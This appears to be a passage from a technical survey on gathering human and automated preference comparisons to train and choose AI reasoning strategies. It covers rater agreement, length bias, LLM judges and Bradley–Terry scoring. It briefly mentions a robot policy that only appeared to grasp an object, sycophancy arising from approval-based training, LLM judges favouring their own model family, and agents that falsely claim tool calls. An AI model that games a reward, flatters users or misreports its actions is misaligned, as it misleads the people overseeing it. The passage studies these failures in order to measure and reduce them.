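Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, report an alpha of 0.47 for five volunteers who compared 120 pairs of answers, meaning they disagreed about 53% as often as chance would predict. For each of 20 questions, the team arranged six answers in a circle and paired each with its two neighbours, which gave six pairs per question instead of the full 15. They excluded a sixth volunteer who agreed less with the others, so alpha for all six would be somewhat lower.

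In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. These raters mostly disagreed about how large a difference has to be for one answer to win. Casu and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so they could not see what threshold each person used. Instructions on when to call a tie might reduce these disagreements.

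Results for reasoning vary much more. In the legal study, alpha was 0.615, and at least two of the three raters gave the same label in 96% of cases. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of three people choosing at random among three labels would agree 78% of the time.

In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), raters compared a model's reasoning about audio with a longer continuation of the same reasoning, and preferred the continuation in 65% of cases. But two people judging the same pair agreed on which was better only half the time (kappa was −0.09). If each had picked the continuation at random 65% of the time, they would have agreed on about 54.5% of pairs. *Long Listening Thoughts* therefore treats the 65% as an overall tendency, not a consensus.

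Legal training and more specific questions may explain part of the difference between these two studies. However, the legal pairs came from different models, and some compared a trained model with its version before training. People agree more easily when one option is clearly better, so agreement is hard to compare across studies. Deep Research Comparator shows this within one study. On four fixed questions, 75–100% of raters preferred GPT Researcher to Perplexity's agent, but on three of the four they split evenly between GPT Researcher and the developers' own baseline.

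Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one criterion in *AVCORP*, both human raters passed all 200 pieces of reasoning and an automated judge passed 199. Each rater agreed with the judge 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. *AVCORP* also reports an adjusted kappa that depends only on the raw agreement. With two labels, this equals 2 × 0.995 − 1 = 0.99.

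A majority vote is the usual way to settle disputes. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Extra raters don't help with mistakes that most people share. A majority vote also makes a 2–1 split look the same as a unanimous verdict. Casu and colleagues instead kept all 600 individual verdicts. Keeping every verdict is usually better, because an analyst can always work out the majority later, and conflicting or wrong votes affect the scores, as a later section explains.

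### What people misjudge

In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. In a model that accounted for length and formatting together, an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's relative number of list items raised its odds of winning by about 34%, and the same increase in bold text raised them by 25%. In the second round, with newly trained models, bold text made no difference and length mattered more.

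People are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. The lowest-rated model in the first round gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time, and many of these probably left something out. Another model gained 98 points relative to a fixed reference model in the second round, while its answers stayed about the same length.

DSArena users seemed to respond to visible signs of thoroughness. Sun and colleagues estimated how nine features of each analysis affected its odds of winning, accounting for which models were competing. A standard-sized increase in the number of figures raised the odds by 68%, compared with 59% for running time and 58% for the number of tables. The number of words had no clear effect after accounting for the other features.

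The team also looked for cases where good presentation and correctness conflicted. In 37 of 500 sampled comparisons, three automated judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%), while the automated judges chose it in 68–78%. In one comparison, a user preferred a report with stronger charts, while two judges favoured the other partly because it did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

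This is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak. With only 37 cases, the true rate for users could plausibly be from about 26% to 57%. The same automated judges also decided which report was more correct, so the comparison favours them.

Counts of words and charts don't measure tone, so these two studies cannot show whether people prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones. A failure can still look convincing, as when Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand that only appeared to be grasping an object. Written reasoning could mislead people in a similar way if it skips the step that fails. Training on users' approval can also make a model tell people what they want to hear, a problem called sycophancy that a later section covers.

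### Do rubrics and stated reasons help?

A rubric tells raters which qualities to judge and what each one means. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that clearer categories help. Two raters labelled the type of reasoning in individual traces, and the researchers later relabelled the traces under a revised scheme. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for models trained to reason at length, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the others. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models' traces contained clearer signals. A better scheme may therefore help little when the text doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, since raters can make the same mistake. A direct test of rubrics would have people judge the same pairs with and without one.

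Asking people for reasons takes little effort, and many give them. In DSArena, 1,751 of the 2,038 votes came with at least one reason tag. The most common were "More complete" (61%), "More accurate" (48%) and "Better charts" (32%). An analyst can use the tags to rank the models separately for each reason. Claude Opus 5 led overall and among votes for completeness and charts, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes for accuracy. Someone who mainly wants correct strategies could give the accuracy votes more weight, although the tag shows only that the user believed the report was more accurate.

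In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons improve what a system learns. Their dataset had 350 comparisons of simulated robot journeys, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained one reward model on the choices alone and another on the choices and the tags. They also tried penalising rewards that were very large or changed sharply from one moment to the next (regularisation). Each reward model then helped to train a robot, with either a low or a high weight on the learned reward. Three people also compared the robots' journeys without knowing which robot was which.

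| Reward model | Success rate, low weight | Success rate, high weight | Blind raters' score, low weight | Blind raters' score, high weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons improved every result compared with choices alone, but adding the penalty without reasons improved every result more. Adding reasons to the penalty raised the success rate at the low weight and lowered it at the high one. The tags may have worked partly by keeping a small reward model from overfitting, which a simple penalty can also do. The experiment did not test whether having to give a reason makes raters more careful.

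### Learning from ordinary use

Special rating sessions are expensive, and asking users to vote can interrupt their work. So developers also look for preferences in what people already do, such as editing a response, asking again or switching to another model.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, starts from the observation that people often revise an assistant's text before they use it. Each edit gives a pair of versions, and the user presumably prefers the edited one. The system can also try to reduce the amount of editing. In the paper's example, a user turns a paragraph summarising an article into bullet points. The edit doesn't show whether this user always wants bullet points or only wants them for this kind of article. An edit is even weaker evidence about strategy. If someone corrects "ten years" to "nine" in the savings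 account answer, the mistake could be in the approach or in the arithmetic.

*Promptile* (2026) suggests pieces of text for a user's prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. It gives lower priority to pieces that the user has often rejected in similar situations.

Retries can become comparisons as well. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that when a user's next message gives feedback, the following response will on average satisfy the user more than the previous one did. In symbols, if R is the user's satisfaction,

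average of [R(later response) − R(earlier response)], given feedback, > 0.

A developer can then treat the later response as the winner. This assumes that later responses are better on average, and *UPSHIFT* lists ways this can fail in a particular conversation. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the new message may move on to the next part of the task, or the user's goals may have changed.

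Even when the later response is better, it may not have come from a better strategy. Suppose a user asks about the savings account, gets an answer in prose, and then adds that the deposits arrive at the end of each year. The model now writes a program and gets the right answer. In the log, strategy C appears to have beaten strategy A, but the model had information when it used C that it lacked when it used A. Switching models creates a similar problem. A user who switches may have disliked the answer, but may also have wanted a faster or cheaper model or been curious.

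People's actions can also conflict with their votes. In DSArena, the analysis that ran longer won 69.3% of the votes when both analyses finished. But when one analysis had finished and users stopped the other, 80.6% of the stops came within ten minutes, while the average analysis took 12 minutes. A system would therefore learn to favour fast strategies from the stops but slow ones from the votes.

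Training on these signals has had mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether it helps to use the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as whether it is positive or negative. Using the content improved performance on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions of WildBench.

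For choosing strategies, a retry or a heavy edit is probably more useful as a sign that a problem deserves a proper comparison than as a comparison itself. Developers can add the user's later clarifications to the original request, run both strategies on the revised request, and give the two new responses to raters who do not know what happened in the original conversation.

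## Collecting comparisons from automated judges

People need a lot of time to read long trajectories, so developers often use software to compare them. The judge can be a program that checks answers, a language model that reads two trajectories and picks the better one, or a reward model that scores each trajectory separately.

### Choosing the kind of judge

When a program can check the answer, it is usually the best judge of correctness. It takes little compute, returns the same result every time, and is unaffected by length or formatting. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses more elaborate checks on coding agents. Some run the project's tests, and others look for changes to files the agent should have left alone.

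A program checks only the requirements that somebody wrote into it, so it can miss differences that a language-model judge would find. Among the systems that Podivilov and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code passed the most checks, at 90.6%. The same model running in the team's own coding agent passed 81.2%. But a language-model judge scored the model's tool use at only 58 out of 100 in Claude Code, compared with 83 in the team's agent.

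A language model is a better judge when the verdict depends on reading the whole trajectory, for example to decide whether a plan made sense or an agent responded sensibly to an error. Each verdict takes at least one long call to the model, so this works best for a limited set of pairs.

A reward model suits reinforcement learning, where the system keeps producing new episodes that need quick scores. The model is trained on existing comparisons, so it reproduces their mistakes, and its scores may be inaccurate for episodes unlike those it was trained on.

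A project can also use all three in turn. The program separates right answers from wrong ones, the language model compares episodes with the same outcome, and the reward model learns from those comparisons.

### A procedure for language-model judges

The judge first needs a rubric that describes good work and lists the faults that outweigh everything else. The rubric in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) gives the lowest of five scores to an agent that claims to have used a tool it never called, and the second-highest to one that completes the whole task but repeats one or two calls. It also requires the judge to list the messages that support its verdict, which makes the judge's mistakes easier to find. For choosing strategies, the rubric should have separate questions about the approach and its execution, as it would for human raters.

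The judge then reads every pair twice, with the episodes in opposite orders. Suppose a judge can see a difference in 60% of pairs and is right about 90% of those, but picks whichever episode comes first in the other 40%. If it reads each pair once, in random order, it is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. If it reads each pair in both orders, its two verdicts on each pair in that 40% contradict each other. Dropping those pairs leaves a set in which 90% of the verdicts are right.

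Podivilov and colleagues use the two orders to measure how much position matters. Their judge gives a score for how much better the second agent did than the first. If s(A,B) is the score with A first and s(B,A) is the score with B first, then

difference between agents = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

effect of order = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2.

For the final results of Claude Opus 4.7 (A) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (B), the two scores were −0.39 and 0.35. The difference was therefore −0.37, in favour of Opus, and the effect of order was only −0.02. Individual verdicts can still depend on the order, because these are averages over many tasks and effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

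The next precaution is to use several judges from model families other than the one being judged. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same 157 comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet trajectories. They picked different winners in 23% of cases. In 18% of all cases each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's. The bias was strongest on the most subjective question, how pleasant the agent was to work with, where each judge favoured its own family's agent in all 11 disagreements.

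*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of three judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This automated grading agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But two of the three judges were also among the nine models tested, so each supplied a third of the score for its own responses. A stricter design would leave out a judge when grading responses from its own model family.

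A pair should go into the training data only if all the judges prefer the same trajectory in both presentation orders. The other pairs are worth keeping in a separate file, because a pair that divides the judges may show that two strategies work equally well. Counting the discarded pairs for each strategy also helps, because if the judges contradict themselves mainly on long trajectories, the filter will remove most of the evidence about strategies that need many steps.

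Finally, people have to check a sample of the judge's answers, because a consistent judge can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score each of 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Larger and newer judges may well do better, but asking the same judge again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

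A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often people agree with the judge. If people agree with 90 of 100 randomly chosen verdicts, the true rate of agreement is probably between 83% and 94%. If they agree with 360 of 400, the range narrows to 87–93%. The sample should include every strategy and some of the discarded pairs.

### How well judges compare whole trajectories

Wang and colleagues released Plan-RewardBench in April 2026 to test judges on agents that use tools. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories in four groups: planning a complex task, recovering from errors, handling requests for which the tools are useless or missing, and refusing harmful requests.

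The team took tasks and tools from Toucan, an existing collection, and had several models attempt each task. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts. In another 8%, fixed rules introduced a fault, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call. The remaining 22% include the near misses. A language model made each near miss by changing one thing in the agent's text in a high-scoring trajectory, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. For example, the new text might follow a constraint that the user has since changed.

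Three automated judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the team used the median. Cases with large disagreements went through further review, and the team dropped those that stayed unclear. It then paired stronger trajectories with weaker ones. Hard pairs differed by one point and easy pairs by at least two. A separate judge compared the trajectories in each pair, and the team kept only the pairs where that judge preferred the higher-scored one. In most groups, the better and worse trajectories have nearly the same average length, so a judge can't do well just by preferring the longer one. But in the group of harmful requests, the worse trajectories are almost twice as long on average.

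Two people also compared 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.71 for planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for useless or missing tools and 0.86 for harmful requests. People can therefore agree on these questions fairly well, but these values don't measure how often the two people agreed with the automated labels.

The team tested 21 judges: 12 general language models, three language models trained to compare answers, and six reward models. The table shows the share of pairs that each of five judges got right. Guessing would give 50%.

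| Judge | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Useless or missing tools | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (language model) | 69.96% | 68.77% | 73.75% | 63.73% | 55.88% |
| INF-ORM 70B (reward model) | 69.21% | 65.03% | 69.78% | 66.91% | 58.53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (language model) | 69.07% | 47.53% | 67.31% | 75.55% | 78.43% |
| GPT-5 (language model) | 68.54% | 45.82% | 69.39% | 69.73% | 84.80% |
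| Skywork V2 8B (reward model) | 66.46% | 61.44% | 75.35% | 65.45% | 56.86% |

The average also includes three other planning groups. Qwen-Plus had the best average, but its lead over the 70-billion-parameter reward model is well within sampling error. Qwen-Plus had produced some of the trajectories, which may have helped or hurt its score. The differences between columns matter more, because a judge's average is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of task. GPT-5, for example, was the best judge of harmful requests but did worse than guessing on hard planning. The best judge of error recovery was a small reward model, perhaps because error messages are an obvious signal.

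Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply on those over 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Language models that read both trajectories at once had the steepest fall. The size of this fall is uncertain because only a few pairs can have reached 32,000 tokens. The longest single trajectory, with its tools and request, had 29,622, and the average in every group was below 7,000. The result is different when length is measured in turns. On trajectories with more than 30 turns, language models were right 65.8% of the time and reward models 52.0%.

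Wang and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. When no tool was needed, judges often marked down direct answers and rewarded useless tool calls. After an error, they tended to reward any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges preferred the agent that had completed the old plan. On harmful requests, some judges preferred "I lack the tools" to a refusal on principle, or overlooked a harmful last step after a long stretch of helpful work.

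A judge's preference for effort could distort the choice of strategy. A judge that rewards tool calls would favour strategy C, which runs a program, even on problems that suit strategy A, and the policy adapter would learn to use C too often. One check is to give the judge pairs in which both strategies succeed and the tool call adds nothing.

Even a judge that is right only 70% of the time can be useful. In a separate experiment, the team had an agent make four attempts at each task in a public tool-use benchmark and let different judges pick one. Picking at random scored 49.32, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have scored 61.47. Qwen-Plus scored 55.14, almost half of the possible gain. A small Llama judge that had scored 50.67% on Plan-RewardBench scored 49.41, hardly better than random.

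### Judging the reasoning behind correct answers

If every answer in a set is correct, a judge can concentrate on how the model reached it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used this idea to build what they call the Thinking Reward Model. They define good reasoning by four criteria, two for its overall organisation and two for its individual steps:

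- The overall line of reasoning is coherent and stays on the problem.
- It avoids needless branches and repeated checks.
- Each step is valid and consistent with the others.
- Each step is concise.

In the savings account problem, solving for the interest rate instead of the number of years would break the first rule. Restarting the simulation after it has given an answer would break the second. The first two criteria are closest to strategy and the last two to execution.

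To build the pairs, the team had seven models from three families make four attempts at each of 64,000 science and mathematics problems. They kept only the correct attempts because, in earlier trials that included wrong answers, the judge had faced awkward choices, such as between a careful solution with one slip and a careless one that happened to reach the right answer.

Full reasoning traces are long and often digress, so the team first turned each one into a graph. They divided the text into steps, and a language model linked each step to the earlier steps it built on. The graph branches where the original model tries an alternative and merges where it combines results. The team then made two shorter versions of each trace from its graph. They used a summary of the whole graph for judging organisation and the path that leads to the final answer for judging individual steps.

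DeepSeek-V3.2 compared each pair on the four criteria and then chose an overall winner. It did this three times in each order, and the team kept only pairs with a consistent winner. About 130,000 comparisons produced 103,000 pairs for training and 1,500 for validation. The process cost about $5,000, or five cents per pair.

Three human experts then checked 400 of the pairs and agreed with 90.0% of the labels, not counting the pairs they called ties. Verdicts from three language models from other companies matched 86.3–93.0% of the labels. Since the team had already removed ties and inconsistent verdicts, agreement would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

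The Thinking Reward Model has 8 billion parameters and gives each trace a single score. It picked the labelled winner in 88.6% of the validation pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, reading the original traces without the graphs, reached only 78.6%, mainly because it called 232 of the 1,497 pairs ties, which the team counted as errors. Random guesses on those pairs would have raised its overall accuracy to about 86%, so the graphs seem to help mostly with close pairs. But the labels also came from the graphs, so this test measures how well each judge reproduces the graph-based method's verdicts.

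Tests on competition mathematics give more independent evidence because the answers are known. Qwen3-8B got 44.7% of problems right with one attempt at each problem in the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students. When it made 16 attempts and the reward model chose one based only on the reasoning, accuracy rose to 64.0%. The gain was smaller for larger models. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for an older reward model that scores individual steps. That two-point lead amounts to three answers in 150, since the competition has 30 problems and the team ran each test five times.

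The team also used the scores in reinforcement learning, where the reasoning score t adjusts the verifiable reward v (1 or 0):

reward = v × (1 − α + α × σ(t)), with α = 0.2.

The function σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer with a reasoning score of 2 gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.98, one with a score of −2 gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.82, and a wrong answer always gets 0. Across three small models, this method raised average accuracy on science and mathematics tests by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the checker alone. For one of the models, it took about 11% more computing time, and the gain almost disappeared when α was raised to 0.8.

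The adjusted reward can favour a less accurate strategy, so Zhang and colleagues' argument that it leaves the set of best policies unchanged doesn't quite hold for choosing strategies. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90% of the time with reasoning that scores −2, and another succeeds 80% of the time with reasoning that scores 2. Their average rewards are 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74 and 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78, so training would favour the second. A smaller α reduces this risk, as does comparing success rates directly before training.

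### When nobody can check the answer

Some strategies lead to work that no program can grade, such as a research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while the team estimated that human researchers would be right 77% of the time.

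Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched others' only 53% of the time. After discussion, overall agreement fell slightly, to 49%, but it rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. The discussion seems to have been most useful for identifying which judgements to trust.

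The final set contains only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% human agreement rate comes from comparing those preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. It therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and agreement on all the proposals would be much lower.

Most of the models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, even Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Its measured accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but most other models did not improve with more reasoning. The models came out between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026, and the later ones were not reliably better judges of this kind of work.

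Baig and colleagues found two causes of error. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite an instruction in the rubric not to. When the team removed the question from the prompt, average accuracy rose by 17 points, but this test used only 18 pairs. Leaving out distracting information may work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

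Asking the judge for more verdicts is unlikely to solve the problem. If 13 verdicts were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 77% of the time. But verdicts from one model tend to share errors, and verdicts from different models may too.

Where correctness can't be checked, an automated judge's preference is weak evidence about which strategy is better. The judge can still answer narrower questions using evidence in the trajectory, such as whether a proposal ignores a stated budget or claims a result that no tool returned. People with relevant experience should make the broader comparison, and confidence ratings can show which of their verdicts deserve more weight. If the work will eventually produce measurable results, it is better to wait for some of them before changing the policy much.

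### Comparing pairs or scoring separately

A judge that reads two episodes together, as in *ArenaRL*, can notice small differences that noise would hide in separate scores. It also doesn't need to keep a consistent scale across thousands of episodes. But its verdict doesn't measure absolute quality, so two agents that fail in the same way get a tie, as Podivilov and colleagues note.

Comparing proposals is not guaranteed to be more accurate than scoring each one separately. Baig and colleagues tested the same models both ways, and Fable 5 was right 60% of the time when comparing and 58% when scoring, a difference of about two pairs. Plan-RewardBench doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because its language models compared pairs while its reward models scored single trajectories.

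Pairwise judging also uses more tokens. Suppose the tool descriptions take up 1,000 tokens and each trajectory 4,500. Scoring two trajectories separately requires 11,000 tokens of input, while comparing them in both orders requires 20,000. The gap widens with more attempts. Eight attempts at one problem form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring each attempt separately takes eight. Tournaments, which a later section covers, reduce the number of comparisons.

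Each comparison also puts two trajectories in one prompt, which may be why accuracy fell faster for pairwise judges on the longest inputs. Scoring each trajectory separately avoids this and removes the effect of order, but a judge can still favour long answers or needless tool calls.

Judging trajectories individually can be combined with comparing them in pairs. Podivilov and colleagues have a judge review each trajectory separately, then use a second call to compare the two. The second call relies mainly on the reviews and uses the trajectories only to check details. This should help with long episodes, though a mistake in a review can carry over into the comparison. Zhang and colleagues use pairwise verdicts as training data and then score new traces one at a time, so the expensive comparisons happen only once.

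For a new task, the safest way to choose a format is to run a small trial. A developer can have people compare about 100 pairs, run the automated judge on the same pairs in both formats, and see which format agrees with people more often on each strategy. The trial needs repeating whenever the judge model changes, since a newer model may have different biases.

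## Turning comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For strategies A and C, with scores r_A and r_C,

P(C preferred to A) = σ(r_C − r_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the scores are equal, each strategy wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring strategy a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Ernst Zermelo studied this model in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

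### Fitting the scores

To find the scores, an analyst looks for the values that make the recorded verdicts most likely. This is the same as minimising the loss

loss = −Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser),

where the sum covers all the comparisons. Suppose C wins 30 of 40 comparisons with A. The loss is 27.7 at a gap of 0 and 25.1 at a gap of 2. It is lowest, at 22.5, where the predicted win rate equals the observed 75%. That happens at a gap of ln(30/10) = ln 3 = 1.10, or about 191 Elo points.

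Forty comparisons leave a lot of doubt about this number. The standard error of the gap is √(1/30 + 1/10) = 0.37, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.81, which corresponds to C winning between 59% and 86% of the time. This interval assumes that the 40 verdicts are independent. If five people each judged the same eight pairs, the verdicts would partly repeat one another and the true interval would be wider.

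If C had won all 40 comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A simple fix is to add half a win to each side, which gives a gap of ln(40.5/0.5) = 4.39.

With more than two strategies, a computer adjusts all the scores together until the loss stops falling. The model can then predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. Suppose C beats A 75% of the time and A beats B 60% of the time. The model multiplies the odds (3 × 1.5 = 4.5) and predicts that C will beat B 82% of the time. This saves many comparisons, but only if the preferences follow the model.

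Developers train a reward model, a neural network, with the same loss. Each pair changes the network in proportion to the probability it gave to the losing option winning. A pair that the network ranks wrongly therefore has a much larger effect than one it already ranks correctly with 95% confidence.

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) show how much this weighting matters. Their scoring model writes an assessment of each response. The response's score is the probability that the model would then answer "Yes" to "Is this response good?" If two responses score 0.6 and 0.2, the first should win 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time. Because the same response can lead to different assessments, they treat the assessment as a hidden variable and average over several samples. On pairs of mathematics solutions, a small Llama model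 trained this way picked the preferred solution 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the weighting, accuracy fell to 62.1%.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose C should win 75% of comparisons, but raters flip 20% of the labels at random. C's observed win rate is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. C still comes out ahead, but confirming this takes about 3.4 times as many comparisons. The number needed to tell a win rate p from an even split is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)², which is 3.0 at 75% and 10.1 at 65%.

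An analyst who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage: (0.65 − 0.20)/(1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.75, but the extra uncertainty remains. The analyst can estimate the flip rate by planting pairs that have a known winner and are about as hard as the real ones.

Random flips make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it unless raters are wrong more than half the time, whereas systematic errors can reverse it even when they are less frequent. If C should beat A in 55% of comparisons, but raters pick the longer episode in 20% of comparisons regardless of quality and A's episodes are always longer, C's win rate falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%. Collecting more labels would make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

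*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which a rater can fall short. One number, β, describes how deliberately the rater chooses. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the episode they think is better. Another number, λ, describes how close the rater's idea of "better" is to the true one. Repeated labels from one rater average out the carelessness but not the misunderstanding, which is the same every time. The team found that a learning system did substantially better when it had information about the rater's competence.

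Filtering labels also changes the scores. Suppose three judges each prefer C 75% of the time, independently of one another, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. C then wins 27 of every 28 remaining pairs, and the score gap rises to ln 27 = 3.30, three times its original size. The filter removes errors, but it also makes C look much better than any single judge's labels imply. A later training step that uses the size of the scores should account for this.

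### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.10 and 100. Analysts usually set the average score to zero, which doesn't affect the choice between two strategies.

Adding a constant to every score can do harm when a system earns a score at each step and can decide how many steps to take. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses one point for each move until it reaches a goal. If someone adds two points to every move, comparisons between excerpts of equal length come out the same. But the agent now gains a point per move, so its best plan is to avoid the goal forever. A reasoning model scored in this way could learn to stop too early or to keep writing, depending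 on a constant that the comparisons don't determine.

Scores on different problems also can't be compared directly, because judges only compare episodes on the same problem. Each problem therefore has its own zero point. If a reward model gives the savings account episode a 3 and the geometry episode a 1, the difference may only reflect an offset between the problems that the comparisons didn't determine. Subtracting each problem's average score before combining problems avoids this. Because the zero point is arbitrary, comparisons also can't show that both strategies are hopeless on a problem, so a separate "both are bad" option is useful.

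Comparisons of whole episodes can't show which step led to the preference either. If a C episode consists of a plan, a program and a final check and scores 1.10 higher than its rival, every way of dividing that 1.10 among the three steps predicts the same verdict. To tell the divisions apart, the analyst needs other pairs in which the episodes share some steps but not others.

Finally, perfectly consistent verdicts don't show how large a difference is. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins some amount otherwise. The gamble is better on average if the win is worth 11 points, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who never errs will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. Judges who are sometimes inconsistent disagree more often about close pairs, and the Bradley–Terry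 model uses this to estimate the size of the difference.

### Judging results or judging decisions

So far, a score has simply been whatever makes one episode beat another. Most research goes further and assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each episode and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount that each decision costs compared with the best one available:

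regret = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in s and then following the best policy. The chance of preferring episode 1 is σ(regret of episode 2 − regret of episode 1).

The two views give different results when luck affects the outcome. Suppose C solves a problem 80% of the time, A solves it 50% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. In one pair of episodes, A succeeds and C fails because the code interpreter crashes. Someone who adds up rewards prefers A with probability σ(1 − 0) = 73%. Someone who judges the choice of strategy prefers C with probability σ(0.3) = 57%, because choosing A gives up 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in expected reward and choosing C gives up nothing.

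For choosing strategies, the judgement based on regret is more useful, because a sound choice will usually work better next time. But that judgement depends on what counts as a decision. If C had failed because of a typo, a rater could treat the typo as a bad decision with a regret of 0.8, and so prefer A instead. This is another reason to ask raters about the strategy separately from its execution.

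The views can also lead to different predictions about unfinished episodes. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the two models make identical predictions when both episodes start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. The distinction therefore matters most for excerpts and for tasks that involve chance.

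Other models fall between summed reward and regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add up the rewards they see and add the value they expect from the final situation. Such a judgement mixes what people want with what they believe will happen next, and those beliefs may be wrong. The model in *SP3O* (2026) relies less than the regret model on raters knowing how the task works.

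To test their idea, Knox and colleagues paid people online to compare routes in a simple delivery game. The driver gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for most other moves. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and systems that learned from the choices under the regret model tended to perform better. The experiment supports the idea that people consider where a route starts and ends. But nothing in the game happened by chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a good decision that fails to a bad one that succeeds by luck.

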